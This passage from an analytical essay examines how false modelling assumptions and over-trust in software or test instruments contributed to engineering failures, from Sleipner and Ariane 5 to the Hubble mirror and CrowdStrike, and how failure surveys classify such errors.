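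The estimate of the wall's strength was closer to a pure modelling error. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, explain that the designers used a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which greatly exaggerated how much compression along a wall helps it to resist shear. Engineers express the pressure on the wall as the depth of water that would produce it:

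| Depth of water | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 62 m | Failure, as predicted by the later analysis |
| 65 m | Failure in the fjord (approximate) |
| 70 m | Greatest pressure the wall had to resist safely |
| 105 m | Strength required, with a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | Strength according to the code's formula |

Since 120 m is more than 105 m, the wall would apparently have satisfied the formula even with the correct shear forces. Statoil's team also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

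The prediction of 62 m came from another finite element program, which Collins and Vecchio had developed at the University of Toronto using extensive tests of how reinforced concrete cracks and fails. They made the prediction after the accident, while working for the firm that had designed the base, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been. It still suggests that the original analysis failed because of how the engineers used finite elements, not because the method was unsuitable.

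The steel reinforcement was also inadequate. A bar across each tricell joint was too short, and the stirrups, steel links that help a wall resist shear, stopped just below where the wall cracked. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall would have withstood about another 20 m of water if the stirrups had continued upwards or the bar had been half a metre longer.

The builders had carried out the same operation on 11 earlier platforms, and that experience was reassuring. Nobody seems to have explained away a warning like the sag at Hartford. The software checked thousands of places on the structure under several hundred load cases and selected the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It did not select the tricell walls because it underestimated the force on them and overestimated their strength. Since its output determined where the engineers checked, their errors were no longer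 independent of the software's. Formal quality assurance did not find the mistake either.

To design the replacement, the engineers went back to the hand methods they had used 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results were available, they had finished the design and the builders had completed most of the construction.

### The Nicoll Highway excavation

On 20 April 2004 an excavation for Singapore's Circle Line railway collapsed beside the Nicoll Highway, killing four workers. The trench was about 30 m deep, with a concrete wall along each side. Nine levels of steel struts held the walls apart, pressing against horizontal beams called walers. An 80 m length of the trench gave way, and the road beside it sank by up to 13 m.

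The wrong assumption led the designers to overestimate the strength of soft clay. When soft clay is forced out of shape, its grains tend to pack more tightly. Water cannot drain out quickly, so the water pressure rises, which reduces the pressure between the grains and weakens the clay. The designers' program, Plaxis, offered two ways to account for this. In Method B, the engineer enters the clay's undrained strength directly. In Method A, the engineer enters the properties of the grains, such as the friction between them, and the program calculates the strength. The designers used Method A with a simple soil model that kept the average pressure between the grains constant. In soft clay this pressure falls, so the calculated strength was too high.

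*Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* (Endicott, 2013) puts the overestimate at about 18%. This reduced the calculated force on the wall by only about 4% in any one stage of digging, but the error built up as the trench went deeper. By the end, Method A predicted about half the wall movement that Method B did, and similarly underestimated the bending. The designers therefore made the walls too weak. STRUCTURE magazine (2021) notes that an excavation this deep in such poor ground would typically need walls about 1.5 m thick, twice as thick as these.

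Tunnels & Tunnelling reports a larger estimate by another engineer, Davies, who calculated that Method A had overstated the strength by about 50%. Part of the difference may be because Endicott's figure is for clay that has fully settled under the weight above it, whereas this clay lay under reclaimed land and was still settling.

The designers were following the program's manual, which recommended Method A. But about three months before the collapse, a university professor pointed out that they should have used Method B at two other places on the project. The designers defended their choice with measurements of wall movement from early stages of digging nearby, but they had misinterpreted those measurements. Senior technical staff at the Land Transport Authority, the client, agreed that the problem was serious, but senior managers did nothing.

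Meanwhile, the walls moved more than the alarm level allowed. In a back-analysis, the engineers lowered the soil strength in the model until its largest wall movement matched the measured one. They then relaxed the alarm level, and later repeated both steps. Neither adjusted model reproduced the shape of the bent wall, and both predicted larger forces in the struts while the measured forces were falling. Oreskes and colleagues had warned that this kind of adjustment can make a faulty model look sound.

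The monitoring system also assumed that danger would show up as too much force in a strut, so its alarms were set to detect only that. The strut at the ninth level never carried more than 35% of its design force. It was barely supporting the wall, but it triggered no alarm. On the morning of the collapse, with the walers visibly buckling, the site engineer checked the computer readings and was reassured that the forces were below the alarm levels.

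The collapse began in the connections between the struts and the walers, where the designers had made a separate calculation error. After some walers buckled nearby in February, the designers strengthened the design with pieces of steel channel. Laboratory tests later showed that even perfectly made connections had only about half the capacity they should have had, and lost most of it once they began to give way. The soil error seems too small to account for that. Endicott also notes that the wall had developed only one of the two hinges (points of permanent bending) it would have needed to fail by itself.

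The official inquiry listed four major causes: the connection design, the two faulty back-analyses, poor monitoring and incorrect use of the program. It also listed 15 contributory causes, including the lack of an independent design review. Endicott calls the misuse of the program and the weak walls "only part of the story". Both left less spare capacity once the connections failed.

### The Citicorp tower

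Citicorp Center is a 59-storey tower in New York, completed in 1977. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, stood the tower on four tall columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners. Large V-shaped braces carry the wind forces to the columns. New York's building code required engineers to check only wind blowing straight at a face, and the design team checked only that.

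Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, reports that LeMessurier reconsidered in 1978, after a student phoned him about the columns, and calculated that wind blowing towards a corner would increase the force in half of the braces by 40%. The effect on the bolts joining the braces was much larger, because the building's weight squeezes the joints together and the bolts resist only the remaining pull. Suppose that wind on a face pulls with 100 units of force and the weight pushes back with 75. The bolts then carry 25 units. If the pull rises to 140, they carry 65, which is 160% more, the increase Morgenstern reports.

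The original design had called for stronger welded joints, but LeMessurier's New York office had accepted the steel company's proposal to use bolts. The office had also classed the braces as trusses instead of columns, which exempted the joints from a safety factor. LeMessurier concluded that a storm likely to occur once in 16 years could bring the tower down. Welders reinforced the joints at night during the summer and autumn of 1978, and the public did not learn why until 1995.

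Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have cast doubt on the way this is often taught, as a clear example of a missing load case that almost caused a disaster. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) analysed a very similar building using wind-tunnel measurements taken 1,000 times a second at 400 points on a model. In corner winds, the moments tending to overturn the building were about 20% lower along the wind and 50% lower across it than in face winds, and the braces were about a quarter less heavily stressed. In NIST's *Blown Away*, Duthinh wrote that a building safely designed for face winds would therefore have been safe in corner winds, and the repairs would have been unnecessary.

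The 2019 study lacked the tower's own wind-tunnel data and a full set of its drawings, and it modelled the building on open ground rather than in Manhattan. Duthinh later obtained the results of the original 1975 tests. *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* reports that these tests included the surrounding buildings and also showed larger overturning moments from face winds. Duthinh suggests that LeMessurier had treated a corner wind as two full face winds acting at once, which would double the force in some braces. The forces on the two faces do not actually peak at the same moment.

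That may be right, but it does not settle the question. Duthinh notes that the current American standard requires engineers to combine 75% of the wind load on each of two faces. In a brace where the two forces add up, this would give 1.5 times the force from wind on one face, more than the 40% increase that worried LeMessurier. Park and colleagues' direct calculation for each brace is stronger evidence than this rule of thumb, although it depends on the substitute data. Morgenstern also reports that the wind-tunnel experts thought the increase could exceed 40%. Duthinh's conclusion also depends on the tower having been safe in face winds, which is less certain if the bolts lacked a safety factor.

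If the NIST researchers are right, the alarm came from a modelling error, though one that erred on the safe side and led to extra strengthening. Either way, the tower is weak evidence about trust in software, since engineers in the 1970s designed such buildings mostly with hand calculations. The team left out corner winds because the building code did not require them.

### A mechanism but not a rate

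Investigations like these can establish the steps by which a wrong assumption leads to a failure, and some of those steps can be tested physically. After Sleipner, the builders tested eight full-scale sections of the structure and confirmed the cause. The Hartford records also show how people responded when measurements contradicted the model.

We cannot tell from these cases how often such errors happen or whether they are becoming more common. Nobody investigates a wrong support that a colleague spotted on the drawings. If engineers made a thousand serious modelling errors and caught all but one, the public would see one collapse, just as if they had made only one error and missed it. Even serious errors in finished designs can stay hidden. According to Industriminne Draugen, engineers had made the same analysis error on the Draugen platform, then under construction, and found it only because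 Sleipner sank. The Citicorp repairs remained secret for 17 years. They began with a phone call about something else, and Lee DeCarolis, who says he was the caller, writes in *Citicorp Building* that he knew nothing about corner winds.

Anyone retelling a case also has to choose among its causes. The Nicoll Highway inquiry listed 19, and a writer interested in software is likely to start with the soil model. Investigators may also have conflicts of interest, such as when an insurer or the original designer is paying them. Counting many failures and classifying them consistently reduces this problem but still misses the errors that people catch in time.

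A single case also cannot show what the same engineers would have done without a computer. Brady compares Hartford with the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. Its engineers had seen clear signs of distress in the steel but refused to believe that their hand analysis was wrong.

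## Spacecraft and software failures: units, reused code and faulty test equipment

The engineers at Hartford and Sleipner chose most of their own modelling assumptions. On spacecraft and software projects, people often inherit an assumption from another team, an earlier product or a piece of test equipment, and may not know they are relying on it. Official investigations of three space failures, and a software company's account of its own failure, describe how this happens. Like the reports on the collapses, they can show how an error went undetected but not how common such errors are.

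### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, on 11 December 1998. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculated its course. On 23 September 1999 the spacecraft fired its engine to enter orbit and passed behind Mars. Its signal vanished 49 seconds earlier than the navigators had predicted and never returned.

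The spacecraft steadied itself with flywheels. Its solar panel was off-centre, so the pressure of sunlight tended to turn the spacecraft, and the flywheels had to absorb the effect. Every so often, small thrusters fired to let the wheels slow down, and each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces how information about these pushes reached the navigators:

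1. The spacecraft sent data about the firing to the ground.
2. A ground program called SM_FORCES calculated the impulse, which is the force of the thrusters multiplied by the time they fired.
3. The program wrote the result to a file.
4. JPL's navigation software read the file and adjusted the predicted course.

A written specification for the file required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES used pound-force seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons. A firing with an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, would change the speed of the 629 kg spacecraft by about 7 cm per second. The navigation software would read the 10 as newton-seconds and calculate a change of only 1.6 cm per second. Noel Hinners, a Lockheed vice president, told reporters that the engineers had forgotten to check the specification. "To be very blunt, it was overlooked," he said, according to the Los Angeles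 Times' *String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault*.

This was a modelling error only in the navigation software, which processed its input correctly but relied on a false assumption about the units. SM_FORCES violated its specification, so ordinary verification would have exposed the mistake, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

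Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The original plan was to flip the spacecraft every day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out, but engineers later dropped the flip and did not tell the navigators.

The navigators had reason to doubt the files for about five months. Formatting errors made the files unusable at first, so the navigators relied on emails telling them when the thrusters had fired. They started using corrected files in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that the files understated the effect of the firings. They could not easily measure by how much, because they tracked the spacecraft through the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line.

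The spacecraft's own computer was calculating the pushes in the correct units and sending the results to Earth. Checking against those figures might have exposed the error, but the navigators didn't learn that the figures existed until long after launch. They had joined the project shortly before launch and had not attended the design reviews. One navigator and a team leader handled the mission while the operations group was running three missions at once.

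The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators raised the discrepancies by email instead of through JPL's formal system for reporting anomalies, so nobody had a duty to resolve them. A second NASA report (2000) described this lack of discipline in reporting problems as central to the accident.

The estimates of how close the spacecraft would come to Mars got worse as it approached:

| | Lowest altitude |
|---|---|
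| Target of the last course correction, on 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate an hour before the engine fired | As low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive | 80 km |
| Estimate after the loss, using the right units | 57 km |

Calculations from Doppler data alone had consistently predicted a lower path than other calculations, and nobody had explained the difference. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed another course correction but did not make one. Nobody had prepared or tested the procedure, the automatic arrival sequence left no time for it, and changing the orbit might have made the orbiter late to relay signals for a lander due in December. Even the lowest estimate was above 80 km. After 30 years of successful navigation by JPL, the perception that "Orbiting Mars is routine" was also widespread.

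On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators met the spacecraft engineers to discuss the discrepancies. The units error came to light two days later.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996, veered off course after about 30 seconds and broke up. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software that had worked on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

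Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 used almost the same inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One of its routines calculated the horizontal bias, a value that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The value always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as quickly, and the value became too large for the integer.

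The failed conversion triggered an error, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit could not take over because it ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as measurements of the rocket's position. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the resulting turn tore the rocket apart.

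The designers had considered such errors. They wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity, which discouraged them from adding protection to every conversion. They analysed each operation that could fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

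That conclusion was true of Ariane 4, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had tested it against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code contained no explanation of why three variables were unprotected, so an outside reviewer would have struggled to notice the assumption.

In terms of the requirements formula, the engineers kept S and changed W. A formal proof that the conversion could never fail would have needed an upper limit on the rocket's horizontal speed as a premise. Writing that limit down might have led someone to check which rocket it applied to.

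The routine served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could resume an interrupted countdown without spending 45 minutes or more realigning the sensors. The team had used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

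Partly out of the same confidence, the engineers dropped a test that would probably have found the error. They had planned to include the real inertial units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they substituted a software imitation. One reason was that they considered the units fully qualified already. They also had practical reasons, such as the limited precision of the artificial test signals, which the Board accepted as technically valid. But the Board concluded that a ground test using Ariane 5's predicted accelerations would have exposed the failure. After the accident, a simulation with the actual trajectory reproduced it.

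The Board also criticised a wider attitude in the programme that software is correct until someone shows it is at fault. Earlier success was a stated reason for dropping a check, which is evidence for the mechanism behind the growth effect. But the engineers trusted a component that had passed its tests, rather than a program that checked other work.

### The Hubble mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope on 24 April 1990 and found within two months that it could not focus properly. The telescope should have concentrated 70% of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The actual radius was 0.7 arcseconds. Hubble's main mirror, 2.4 m across, was too flat towards its edge.

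The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had shaped Hubble's mirror by repeatedly testing its surface and polishing away the errors. A mirror shaped like part of a sphere is easy to test, but Hubble needed a slightly different curve. The opticians therefore used a null corrector, a set of lenses or mirrors that makes a correctly shaped mirror look spherical. They polished wherever the mirror did not look spherical.

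Perkin-Elmer designed a new type, the reflective null corrector, with two small mirrors and a lens. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the company relied on this instrument alone to guide the final polishing and certify the result. The finished mirror matched the instrument's template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, better than the contract required. But the template was wrong, so the opticians had polished its error into the mirror.

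The lens in the instrument was 1.3 mm out of place, although it had to be placed to within a hundredth of a millimetre. Some records are missing, so the investigators could only reconstruct the likely cause. Perkin-Elmer's staff positioned the lens with a metal rod of known length, and located the end of the rod by reflecting light off it through a small hole in a cap. The cap had a non-reflective coating, but some of it had broken away beside the hole. The light probably bounced off the cap instead of the rod, 1.3 mm from the rod's end. The adjusting screws then could not move the lens far enough, so someone inserted spacers. When the investigators tried the measurement themselves, they found the mistake easy to make.

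Two other instruments showed the error before launch. One, the inverse null corrector, imitated the light returning from a perfect mirror, and the staff used it to align the main instrument before each test. The resulting pattern should have been straight lines, but it was distorted every time. The staff blamed the distortion on the spacing of the inverse corrector's lenses.

The staff had guided the early polishing with the refractive null corrector, an older design made of two lenses. They used it again in 1981 to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror, which the reflective instrument could not do because its mirrors had holes in the middle. The refractive corrector also revealed the error, but they dismissed the reading because they considered the instrument less precise.

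| | Fraction of a wavelength |
|---|---|
| Accuracy Perkin-Elmer expected of the reflective null corrector | 0.01 |
| Actual error in the mirror | About 0.4 |
| Accuracy of the inverse null corrector, as calculated in 1990 | Better than 0.14 |
| Accuracy of the refractive null corrector, as calculated in 1990 | Better than 0.02 |

The staff had some reason for their doubts. Neither instrument was known to be accurate to 0.01 of a wavelength, and the inverse corrector did contain a small design error. But an instrument too crude to certify a mirror may still reveal a large error, and this mirror's error was about three times the inverse corrector's margin of error and 20 times the refractive corrector's. Both instruments also showed the same kind of distortion, which would have been unlikely if they had separate faults.

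Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of an error in the trusted checker itself, although the checker was an optical instrument and not a program. NASA concluded that Perkin-Elmer ignored less accurate independent tests because it believed only the reflective null corrector was accurate enough. When other measurements incidentally produced such evidence, the staff explained it away.

Other safeguards failed too. The designers had intended the spacing of the instrument's parts to be recheckable at any time, but the rod had been lengthened for Hubble and no longer fitted inside the assembled instrument. Quality inspectors did not know that staff were building the instrument, because the work took place behind a locked door and the inspectors had no access. The project was far over budget and under threat of cancellation, so managers gave little attention to a mirror that seemed to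 be going well.

A full test of the assembled optics would have cost about as much as the optics themselves. People on the project considered and rejected simpler tests that could have caught a gross error. Eastman Kodak had made a backup mirror and tested it with two null correctors of different designs. The investigators had every reason to believe its shape was correct, but NASA had chosen to fly Perkin-Elmer's mirror.

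### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs partly in the core of the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but their failure disrupted hospitals and airlines.

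The update was a file of patterns for Falcon to look for in a computer's activity, and contained no new program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this type of pattern listed 21 fields, while the code on customers' computers supplied values for only 20. Before each release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new file against the definition, as if all 21 values would be available, so it approved a file containing a pattern that used the 21st. When Falcon tried to read that value, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

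The mismatch had existed since February, but nobody noticed because the earlier patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon never looked for the missing one. All 12 automated test cases and the first four patterns that the company released used the wildcard, so their success provided no evidence about the 21st field.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the July update: the testing done in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of the earlier releases. All three shared a weakness, because none involved Falcon reading a 21st value.

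Companies rarely name trust in a checking program as a reason for a failure, but CrowdStrike did so in its statement. The statement indicates that while the company relied on the validator, staff did not test each new pattern in the part of Falcon that would read it, and did not release pattern files in stages. The company was more cautious with new versions of Falcon's code. It tried them first on its own computers and then with early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The statement does not show that CrowdStrike made more mistakes because it had the validator, or that the company had been more careful before.

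Falcon also did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list, which was an ordinary programming defect. Such a check would have prevented the crash even though the premise was false.

### Who could have seen the false premise

| | False premise | Who could have seen it | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | The file is in newton-seconds | Lockheed's programmers, from the specification; JPL's navigators, from the spacecraft's own figures | A few hours or days of work |
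| Ariane 5 | The horizontal bias will fit in 16 bits | Engineers who knew both the unprotected variables and the new trajectory | A calculation, or a ground test with simulated signals |
| Hubble | The test instrument is correctly assembled | The staff who saw the contrary readings | Time to investigate them, or a simple test for gross errors |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon supplies 21 values | The developers of the new pattern type | One more test case, or an automatic comparison of the two numbers |

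(The costs for Mars Climate Orbiter are a rough estimate, based on how quickly the error emerged once the two teams met.)

The Mars Climate Orbiter and Hubble teams had measurements that contradicted the assumption behind the error months or years before the failure, but they needed someone with the time and authority to investigate. Ariane 5 and CrowdStrike had no such warning, because their tests were based on the same false assumption as the software. Finding the error required a different input rather than more runs of the same tests, such as Ariane 5's own trajectory or, for CrowdStrike, a pattern without a wildcard.

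In hindsight, all these checks look easier than they would have been at the time, because we now know which premises were false. The people on these projects would have had to check every premise that might have been false. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board acknowledged that reviews on a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of potential problems.

Some kinds of premise are much easier to check in full than others. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a program that compared the numbers of fields for every pattern type on every platform. Software can check units almost as easily if each file records them. But nobody can list every physical fact that a mirror test depends on, such as the state of the coating on a small metal cap. An independent measurement, even a crude one, is more useful there because it can reveal a large error whose cause nobody has guessed.

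## Counts of failures and their causes

Investigators have also collected hundreds of failures and sorted them by cause. Broadly, these collections contain many misjudged loads, supports and requirements, and few mistakes in arithmetic or code, as we would expect if errors are concentrated in the assumptions. But surveys of structural failures show the same pattern around 1980, when engineers still did many calculations by hand, so software cannot fully explain it.

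### Structural surveys

In the 1970s Matousek and Schneider examined 800 cases of damage to structures. *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) reprints the main results. Planning and design accounted for 37% of the errors and construction for 35%. Of 295 cases involving a mistake in planning or design, 34% were conceptual errors and another 34% were errors in the structural analysis.

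The analysis category includes modelling errors, such as forgetting a load, and computation errors, such as misplacing a decimal point. Even if every case in both categories were a modelling error, they would make up only about 200 of the 800 cases.

Matousek and Schneider also asked, for 723 of the cases, whether anyone had considered the influence that started the damage. In 26% nobody had, in another 26% someone had considered it incorrectly, and in 16% they had considered it too little. Together these make up 68% of the cases, or about three-quarters of those in which the answer was known. In most of the rest, people had known about the danger and accepted the risk. The 68% is closer to a count of false assumptions, though it includes those made by builders as well as designers.

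A survey by Walker from about 1980 separates the two kinds of error better:

| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Misjudging the loads or how the structure would really behave | 36% |
| Misjudging the loads on connections or how they would really behave | 7% |
| Inaccurate assumptions about supports, hinges and similar details | 3% |
| Serious mistakes in calculations and drawings | 7% |
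| All other causes, such as unsafe erection, misuse and decay | 47% |

The first three rows are modelling errors and add up to 46%. Computation errors make up at most 7%, since their row also includes mistakes in drawings. Modelling errors were therefore at least about 87% of the two kinds combined (46 out of 53), so perfect software could have raised their share by at most about 13 percentage points.

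Hand calculation was not especially reliable, so many arithmetic mistakes must have been caught before they could cause a failure. A colleague can find a wrong sum by repeating the calculation, but repeating it will not reveal a forgotten load. The share effect therefore probably began with human checkers.

Frühwald and colleagues added their own survey of 127 failures in timber structures, mostly in the Nordic countries and Germany. About half came from investigation reports and the rest from books, journals and student theses. Where a failure had several causes, the person coding it divided the case among them. Design for mechanical loads accounted for 41.5% of the total, design for moisture and other environmental effects for 11.4%, and mistakes on the building site for about a quarter.

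These categories do not separate wrong assumptions from arithmetic mistakes either, but how the structures failed gives a clue. The most common failure was instability, in 30% of cases, usually because bracing was missing or too weak. Frühwald and colleagues found it hard to understand why engineers had trouble with something so basic. Forgetting a brace is not an arithmetic mistake, although some of the missing braces were temporary ones that builders should have put up during construction.

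### Confidential reports

Surveys of damage leave out the errors that people catch in time. CROSS, a British scheme where engineers report safety concerns in confidence, collects some of them. Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, counts more than 1,000 published reports in 20 years and says several recent submissions concern computer modelling.

In one of them, a house needed a concrete slab to carry masonry walls that did not line up with the walls below. To save time, the designers modelled the masonry as thin concrete walls. The software treated these as stiff beams and so underestimated how far the slab would sag and how much steel it needed. The builders put in less than half the necessary reinforcement, and the slab cracked. Nobody had done a basic hand calculation or an independent review of the model.

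CROSS's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling* describes a similar mistake in another building and lists four related reports, including the one about the slab. The engineer who submitted it remembered the mistake after reading one of those reports. A run of such reports may therefore mean that modelling errors are becoming more common, or only that engineers are recognising a problem they have read about.

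Some reported errors come from the software rather than the user. CROSS (2026) published a report about a steel section whose properties were wrong in the design software's own database. This was a defect in the vendor's product, and the engineer took the faulty data on trust like other inputs. The Institution of Structural Engineers, whose journal carries CROSS reports, also held a roundtable on the safety risks of AI in June 2025, though a roundtable can identify risks without showing how often they cause errors.

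### Software and control systems

The figure that people quote most often for control systems comes from *Out of Control*, a booklet by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives its breakdown of 34 incidents by primary cause:

| Primary cause | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
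| Changes after the system entered service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Coding errors can account for at most the 15% under design and implementation, so specification errors outnumber them by at least about three to one. But the sample is only 34 incidents, and it is old, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) has the same analysis as the first edition of 1995. Even if the incidents had been a random sample, the true share of specification errors could have been anywhere from about 27% to 62%. A training course, *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems*, nevertheless quotes the 44% to support the statement that "most accidents are caused by poor requirements".

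In a 1993 paper, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied 87 safety-related errors in the Voyager spacecraft's software and 122 in Galileo's. Engineers found all of them before launch, during integration and system testing, the late stages in which they put the parts together and test the whole. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises the paper.

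Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the process that made the mistake likely. In about half the faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software did something other than what its requirements called for, mainly because developers had misunderstood or not recognised a requirement. Where parts of the system interacted wrongly, the cause was overwhelmingly poor communication between teams. Nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements involved requirements that nobody had identified.

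Simple coding mistakes are easier to find earlier, when programmers test each part separately, so misunderstandings probably cause most of the errors left for system testing. NASA (2013) describes a similar result from an internal review, in which engineers traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of requirements, designs or interfaces rather than to coding errors.

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* is the largest recent collection of this kind. It covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. Teams at NASA judged that 40% resulted from missing code, including code for situations nobody had anticipated. They classed ten incidents (18%) as traditional programming errors and attributed none to a compiler, an operating system or another development tool.

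Since the table gives a date for each incident, it allows a rough test of whether the shares have changed:

| | 1962–1999 | 2000–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 23 | 32 |
| Programming errors | 6 (26%) | 4 (13%) |
| Missing code | 8 (35%) | 14 (44%) |

Both changes are in the direction the share effect predicts, but with so few incidents, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

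### How the coding affects the result

Prokop's teams decided whether code was missing by asking whether adding some could have averted the problem. People who know how a failure ended can easily think of a line of code that would have helped, even if nobody could reasonably have thought of it beforehand. Prokop acknowledges that these judgements are subjective. The teams thought that 16% of the incidents had causes the projects could not reasonably have discovered in advance.

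Some of the classifications are also debatable. The table classifies Ariane 5 as a programming error and Mars Climate Orbiter as a data error. The reverse would be just as reasonable, because Ariane's programmers relied on an assumption that was false for the new rocket, while the orbiter's ground software violated its written specification. In a list of 55, reclassifying one entry changes a category's share by nearly two percentage points.

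The cause assigned to a failure depends on how far back the investigator goes. After Lutz's first step, a fault looks like a failure to follow requirements, which verification should catch, but after the second it looks like a misunderstanding. In a study of spacecraft accidents, Leveson found that several official reports implicated the software but never investigated how it was developed. Anyone classifying those accidents from the reports would have had to stop at the first step.

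Investigators also tend to find the kind of error they know best. The timber survey combined cases from four groups, whose results differed widely:

| Source of cases | Cases | Design for mechanical loads | Manufacturing errors and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lund University, mainly from published literature | 67 | 44% | 4% |
| VTT, a Finnish research centre | 30 | 39% | 11% |
| SP, a Swedish testing institute | 18 | 31% | 36% |
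| A Swedish timber consultant | 12 | 50% | 0% |

SP specialises in the quality of wood products. Frühwald and colleagues think SP is more likely to be called in when someone suspects the product is at fault, and that all investigators are more likely to find errors in their own field. A specialist in computer modelling would presumably find more modelling errors.

The percentages also depend on the counting rule. When Frühwald and colleagues counted every cause in full instead of dividing cases between causes, design for mechanical loads rose from 41.5% to 54.3% of the same 127 failures. A failure also has to be investigated before anyone can classify its cause. Frühwald and colleagues found press reports of about 50 failures in Germany and Austria in the snowy winter of 2005–06, but could not obtain details of any investigations. They believe some of these failures were never investigated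 because people immediately blamed the snow, in which case no survey will include any design error that contributed to them.

### The missing denominator

Gardner went further than the surveys in *Automation of the design process*. He argued that proven software would almost eliminate errors in manual computation, and that most computer-related design errors come from poor modelling or from not understanding the software's limits. He concluded that computers had changed the type of error and could raise or lower the risk, depending on the circumstances. His main evidence was the Hartford and Sleipner failures, and he gave no error rates.

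Testing the growth effect requires the rate of modelling errors per project before and after the software arrived. None of the collections described here includes these rates. They list failures without counting the similar projects that succeeded.

A study of about 600 failures reported in the American magazine Engineering News-Record between 1975 and 1986 found that 86% involved reinforced concrete and only 3% involved timber. Frühwald and colleagues point out that many American timber buildings are not designed by engineers, so they may seldom appear in an engineering magazine. The figures therefore don't show that concrete is about 30 times as dangerous as timber.

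For a voluntary scheme such as CROSS, the number of reports about modelling errors depends on four things:

reports = N × e × d × r

Here N is the number of models that engineers build, e is the average number of modelling errors in each, d is the chance that someone discovers an error, and r is the chance that they report it. If engineers build 10,000 models with an average of 0.1 errors each, discover 5% of the errors and report 10% of those, the scheme receives five reports. If they later build 40,000 models with an average of 0.05 errors each, and d and r stay the same, the scheme receives ten reports, twice as many as before, even though the average model has half as many errors.

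The growth effect could even reduce the number of reports to a confidential scheme while the designs became more dangerous. When the office in the earlier example drops its hand checks, it also stops finding 40 near misses a year that somebody might have reported.

Following one large project over many years would at least provide a denominator for the error counts. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes successive releases of the Space Shuttle's flight software, which was first used in 1981. An analyst could count the errors of each kind per thousand lines of new code in each release. But the work kept changing as engineers added an experimental autopilot, new hardware and, after the Challenger accident, many safety features. A rise in requirements errors might have come from harder requirements rather than less careful checking.

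## Experiments on analysts, faulty tools and AI-built models

Surveys of failures leave out the work that went well, whereas in an experiment researchers set the problem and can count every attempt. Researchers have given many analysts the same problem, given people a tool that is sometimes wrong, and asked AI systems to build models. Few of these experiments include a comparison group without the tool, which a test of the growth effect requires.

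### Many analysts, one problem

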